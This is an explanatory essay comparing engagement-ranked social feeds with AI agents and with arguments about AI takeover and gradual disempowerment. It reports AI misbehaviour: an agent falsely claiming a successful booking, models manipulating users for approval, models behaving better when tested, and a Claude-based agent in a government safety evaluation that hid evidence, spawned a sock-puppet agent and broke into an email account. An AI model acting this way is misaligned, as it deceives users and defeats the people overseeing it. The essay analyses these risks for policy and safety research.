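In autumn 2026, Meta and OpenAI began competing over personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Meta's is called Muse. OpenAI announced its own, Dots, on 29 September, along with a plan costing $500 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots are always on, and each has its own computer in the cloud (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*). The agents can access users' emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

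Meta's Muse is free, and Meta has promoted it inside Instagram. At launch, OpenAI's Dots were available only on plans costing $100 or more a month. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, adds that both companies expect agents to tie people more closely to their services. An agent that has learned a user's travel habits and has access to all her accounts is inconvenient to replace, so she may stay even if she is dissatisfied. Retention would then be a poor measure of how well the agent serves her.

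Agents also have an advantage over feeds, because users tell them what they want. A woman who asks for a direct flight under $400 that lands before noon has stated a preference that clicks could not reveal. The company can check whether the flight meets her conditions and reward the agent for that instead of for her reaction. Her request will still leave things out. She may not think to mention that she hates leaving home at four in the morning, and an agent that considers only her stated conditions may well book a flight that requires it.

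Ratings are an especially weak check on work that users cannot see. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, the model falsely reported a successful booking because the simulated user saw only its message, not the failed attempt. A real traveller would discover that the report was false at the airport, days after giving it a positive rating.

Some costs to users may never be discovered. Suppose a man asks an agent for a hotel room under $200, and two rooms are suitable. One costs $180, and the other costs $195 and pays the agent's owner a $20 commission. He would be happy with either, so if the agent books the second, his rating will not show that he paid $15 more than he had to. If the owner deliberately rewards the agent for commissions without telling the user, this is corporate misuse. But an owner with no such plan could cause a similar problem by counting completed purchases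 as a sign of good service. The agent might then learn to book something whenever a user is undecided, even when the best advice is not to travel.

An agent can also act on a user's passing mood. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people whose AI took their side became less willing to apologize, but they still had time to reconsider before they next saw the other person. An agent with access to a man's email could send his sister an angry message while he is still angry. He might give the agent a thumbs-up that evening, but the company would have no rating from his sister.

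## What the case shows about more capable AI

An agent that sends one angry email harms one family, and its owner can retrain it afterwards. Some researchers expect much worse. They see engagement-ranked feeds as an early and fairly mild case of a failure that could become catastrophic as AI becomes more capable. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fairly simple systems that optimize a proxy already harm people on a large scale.
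2. Companies kept using the proxy after they learned of the harm.
3. More capable systems will exploit their proxies harder.
4. Commercial pressure to use such systems will remain.

These premises are a reason to expect more harm, but not a sufficient reason to expect a catastrophe. People can repair a great deal of harm while they have the power to do so, so the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that they will at some point lose that power. The main versions of the argument differ mostly in their account of how people would lose it.

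### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, the researcher behind training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign that wants a man's vote can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. A friend can't use trial and error to help him decide whether the candidate would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects people to get even better at pursuing easily measured goals relative to other goals.

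Institutions will then use AI to pursue proxies, and the proxies will gradually separate from what people wanted.

| What people want | Proxy | What eventually raises the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that serve their customers | Profit | Manipulating customers and capturing regulators |
| Protection from crime | Few complaints and a sense of security | Suppressing complaints and hiding police failures |
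| Laws that solve problems | The appearance of solving them | Ever more convincing stories about how things are going |

Facebook's 2018 formula would fit as a fourth row, with comments as the proxy and quarrels between strangers as a way to raise it.

Christiano writes that people will at first notice such failures and fix them with better proxies or special rules. As the systems grow more complicated, people will need AI to find the fixes, and they will have to train that AI on something measurable too. Eventually, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" will work against any large fix. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Facebook in 2020, when Zuckerberg would accept a broader fix to the MSI formula only if it did not materially reduce MSI.

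Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, which has no counterpart in feeds. Training selects systems that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes has a reason to score well, since good scores lead to wider use, and those scores do not distinguish it from a system that simply aims to help. Rewarding systems that seem nice therefore favours those that are best at seeming nice. If many influence-seeking systems stopped cooperating at once, for instance during a war, people might be unable to recover.

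Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, doubted that the slow failure would last long. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expected them to use it to build better AI and "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they had lost the power to reverse such things, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. The history of feeds gives reason to doubt the first prediction, because people have always had the power to reverse click maximization and most large feeds still rank by engagement. Better AI would help with technical problems, but these were not the obstacle at Facebook in 2020.

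### Models that game their grading

In the same 2019 discussion, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would avoid a catastrophe. He was far more worried by November 2026, when he told the audience at his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and that nobody could stop them, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

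Christiano knows the field as well as anyone, but these figures are his judgment, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

Christiano's reasons do resemble the problem with feeds. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that he and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score and not for helping. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, in order to complete a challenge. To get past a human who maintained the software, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

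Companies can improve the grading, for example by penalizing tricks like these. But according to Patel's summary of Christiano's view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), better graders will help only for the next few generations of models. A rating is of little use if the grader cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good. Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

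### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could lead to catastrophe even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, and people's votes and purchases also lose much of their influence. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

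Problems in one system can also spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

In discussing culture, they write that experiments and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that AI could search for psychological weaknesses more efficiently. Societies do develop "antibodies", such as a general wariness of spam, but this has taken decades, and faster change would leave less time for it.

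Facebook's record fits the argument that a company has more reason to care about people when it needs them. Facebook depended on people to open the app and post, so it had a strong reason to act quickly when the 2018 formula drove away users in India. A company that filled its feed with AI-made videos and sold mainly to other companies' AI agents would have less reason to care whether people were satisfied.

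That is speculation, as is much of the scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Governments could interrupt it. People who lose influence slowly would also have years to object, although Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### How well the premises hold

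Feeds harm many people, but most of the measured harms are small. Average effects on well-being are slight, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs users much less than the platforms are worth to them. Some harms are severe, such as when Meta's recommendations introduced children to predators. Someone who knew only this record would expect AI that optimizes a proxy to be worth having, even though it would steadily harm many people and do terrible harm to a few.

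Companies did keep the proxy, but not every part of it. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and OpenAI withdrew within days an update that made its model flatter users. The premise that companies kept the proxy applies much better to faults whose repair would have reduced engagement than to faults that embarrassed the company or drove users away.

More capable systems are better at finding whatever raises their score, so they will exploit a bad proxy harder. A model that understands people well will use that understanding to win approval if its training rewards approval. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, learned which few simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. But greater capability also makes it easier for a willing company to replace a bad proxy with a better objective. A language model can read a post and judge whether it is hostile, which a count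 of comments cannot do, and a user can tell an agent in one sentence what she wants.

Commercial pressure will almost certainly remain, but it does not always lead to harm. A firm that uses AI to pay invoices will hear from its suppliers when the payments are wrong, so an AI developer whose product only looks good will lose customers. The pressure does more damage when customers enjoy something that harms them, such as flattery, or cannot see what the AI has done, such as taking hidden commissions. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms which insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that hand decisions over to AI. That competition could affect even firms that find out when their AI makes mistakes, such as the one paying invoices.

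Feeds provide almost no evidence that people will lose the power to correct AI. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people could not undo this because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them. Social media creates a much weaker dependence. Students want to be paid to stop using Instagram, and publishers rely on it for readers, but Zuckerberg could order a chronological feed tomorrow and the software could not stop him.

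### Where the comparison breaks down

Most feeds pick each post for the reaction it is likely to get now. Some, like Pinterest's, look further ahead, but they still only choose what to show. Nobody has directly tested Russell's claim that feeds make users more predictable in order to earn more clicks. Unlike these feeds, the Claude agent in the British test worked through several steps towards a goal and changed its approach when a person got in the way.

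Feeds do not resist correction either. When Facebook's staff wanted to change a weight, they had to persuade their managers, but the ranking software did nothing to prevent the change. In 2018 they designed a new points system for the whole News Feed in little more than a month.

The harms of feeds also develop slowly, and scientists disagree about them. The slow pace gave researchers, journalists and courts time to investigate. The disagreement excuses some of the delay, because a company may reasonably hesitate over a disputed harm. It might act much faster in an obvious emergency, so its record on reshares is weak evidence of how it would respond to one. However, Christiano warns that a slow failure may never include a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

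We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether AI systems will escape their owners' control, but a good deal about how owners behave while they still have it. Companies with full control of simple software took years to correct faults when they stood to lose something by doing so. Such delays would matter even if more capable AI never resisted anyone, because delay is more dangerous when harm grows quickly.

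| Months until correction | Total harm if it stays constant | Total harm if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 63 |
| 12 | 12 | 4,095 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how fast the harm from a future system would grow. But Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is meaningful risk within the next six to twelve months, and Facebook took about a year to limit reshares for a few topics.

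### Feeds as practice for alignment

If feeds are a mild case of the problem, repairing them might teach researchers how to repair worse ones, as Vendrov and Nixon proposed in 2019. They listed several problems that feeds share with far more capable AI, such as learning people's goals from what they say and making the most of the small amount of carefully considered feedback available. Feeds also have to withstand manipulation by intelligence agencies and marketers, who have more resources than any company's own testers could have. With so many users, researchers would soon find out which ideas worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that a robust solution for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the alignment problem for advanced AI, but could also imagine 0.1% or 90%.

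Their essay originally blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a comment by Rohin Shah, Vendrov added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". He said the main argument did not depend on those harms, and he was right, since engineers can learn from a system that has never hurt anyone. The admission is a bigger problem for the argument that infers a risk of catastrophe from the harm done by feeds. Internal documents and large field experiments have since improved the evidence, but the experiments have mostly found small effects.

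Some research on recommenders has carried over to more capable AI. Carroll studied preference shift in recommenders before he and his colleagues showed that chat models can learn to manipulate simulated users for approval. Language models have also helped recommender research. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, used one to find hostile posts. But the companies own the platforms, and outsiders who want to test a new ranking on a real feed have often had to make do with browser extensions.

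Vendrov and Nixon also saw risks in learning to control feeds. A company can use the methods that reduce anger in a feed to increase it instead. People who trust a well-behaved feed may also trust more capable AI that the same methods cannot control. Working on feeds is poor practice for controlling such AI because more capable AI might try to deceive the people who test it, and a feed never does.

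### Practical lessons

A company can begin by stating whose interests an objective serves. "Users" is rarely precise enough. For example, when an agent books a hotel room, the traveller wants a low price, the hotel wants a guest and the agent's owner may want a commission. A written statement gives customers and courts something to compare with the agent's behaviour, but it does not bind the company by itself. Facebook promised meaningful interactions and then used comment counts to measure them.

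The company also needs to measure outcomes that the proxy does not cover. Users' approval could not reveal the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had also used approval in training. A later outcome, such as whether people who sought advice about a quarrel have made up, would be a better test, but it would become another proxy if staff trained the model on it. The company therefore has to keep some measures out of training. Even these might fail if the model recognizes when it is being tested and behaves better then.

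Outsiders need data as well. Most of what the public knows about the 2018 formula comes from Frances Haugen's disclosures. Meta's settlement with the states is better than relying on whistleblowers. It provides for an auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" who may communicate with the attorneys general, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). But the reports will apparently stay confidential, so parents and most researchers would have no more access than before.

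Data is also not enough, because a company may not fix a fault that its own staff have found. Facebook's researchers had better data than any outsider and still could not get a wider limit on reshares approved. It is safer to decide in advance which test result will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it. OpenAI's promise to treat sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release is a step in this direction, but OpenAI still decides whether its own model has failed.

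### How long correction took

The table measures the delay for five faults, starting from the point when the company clearly had evidence.

| Fault | Evidence | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 27 April 2025 | Previous version restored, 29 April 2025 | 2 days |
| Lost Facebook users in India | April 2018 | New formula by the end of September 2018 | 5 months |
| False posts spreading through reshares | Staff proposed limits, April 2019 | Limits for a few topics, spring 2020 | About 1 year |
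| Divisive posts drawing more clicks | Researcher's analysis, November 2018 | Wider tests of a lower weight on political posts, August 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Teenagers' late-night use of Instagram | Internal presentation, August 2022 | Overnight block due by the end of February 2027 | 4 years 6 months |

These cases are not a random sample, and the starting dates are debatable. If the emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 count as evidence, the company took more than a month to act. Some faults were also easier to fix than others, since restoring an old version of a model is easier than designing a new formula. Still, Facebook acted fastest on the fault that was driving users away.

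Eight years and seven months passed between Facebook's overhaul in January 2018 and the judgment of 26 August 2026 that put Meta's settlement into effect. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises changes "within months", which is accurate only when counted from the settlement. EPIC credits "years of pressure from advocates, families, and Attorneys General" for the result.

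The long interval is not the time it took to correct a single mistake. The 2018 formula's main harm was spreading anger and falsehoods, and Facebook had repaired parts of it before the settlement, which mainly limits teenagers' hours. Engagement ranking itself remains the default under the settlement, so it still has not been corrected.

AI chatbots were already available to teenagers when the states reached that agreement. Meta's strictest limits can lapse if a large new platform refuses to match them, but the settlement's definition of such a platform excludes products whose primary function is AI chat. An AI companion could have 10 million American teenagers talking to it for two hours a day without counting as such a platform, and the settlement would put no pressure on its owner to limit their use at night.

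The exclusion makes some sense in an agreement about videos and images, but it leaves a gap in Meta's reasoning. If teenagers who reach a limit move to another app, some will move to a chatbot. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose state had taken Meta to trial, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expect the states to put growing pressure on chatbot companies.
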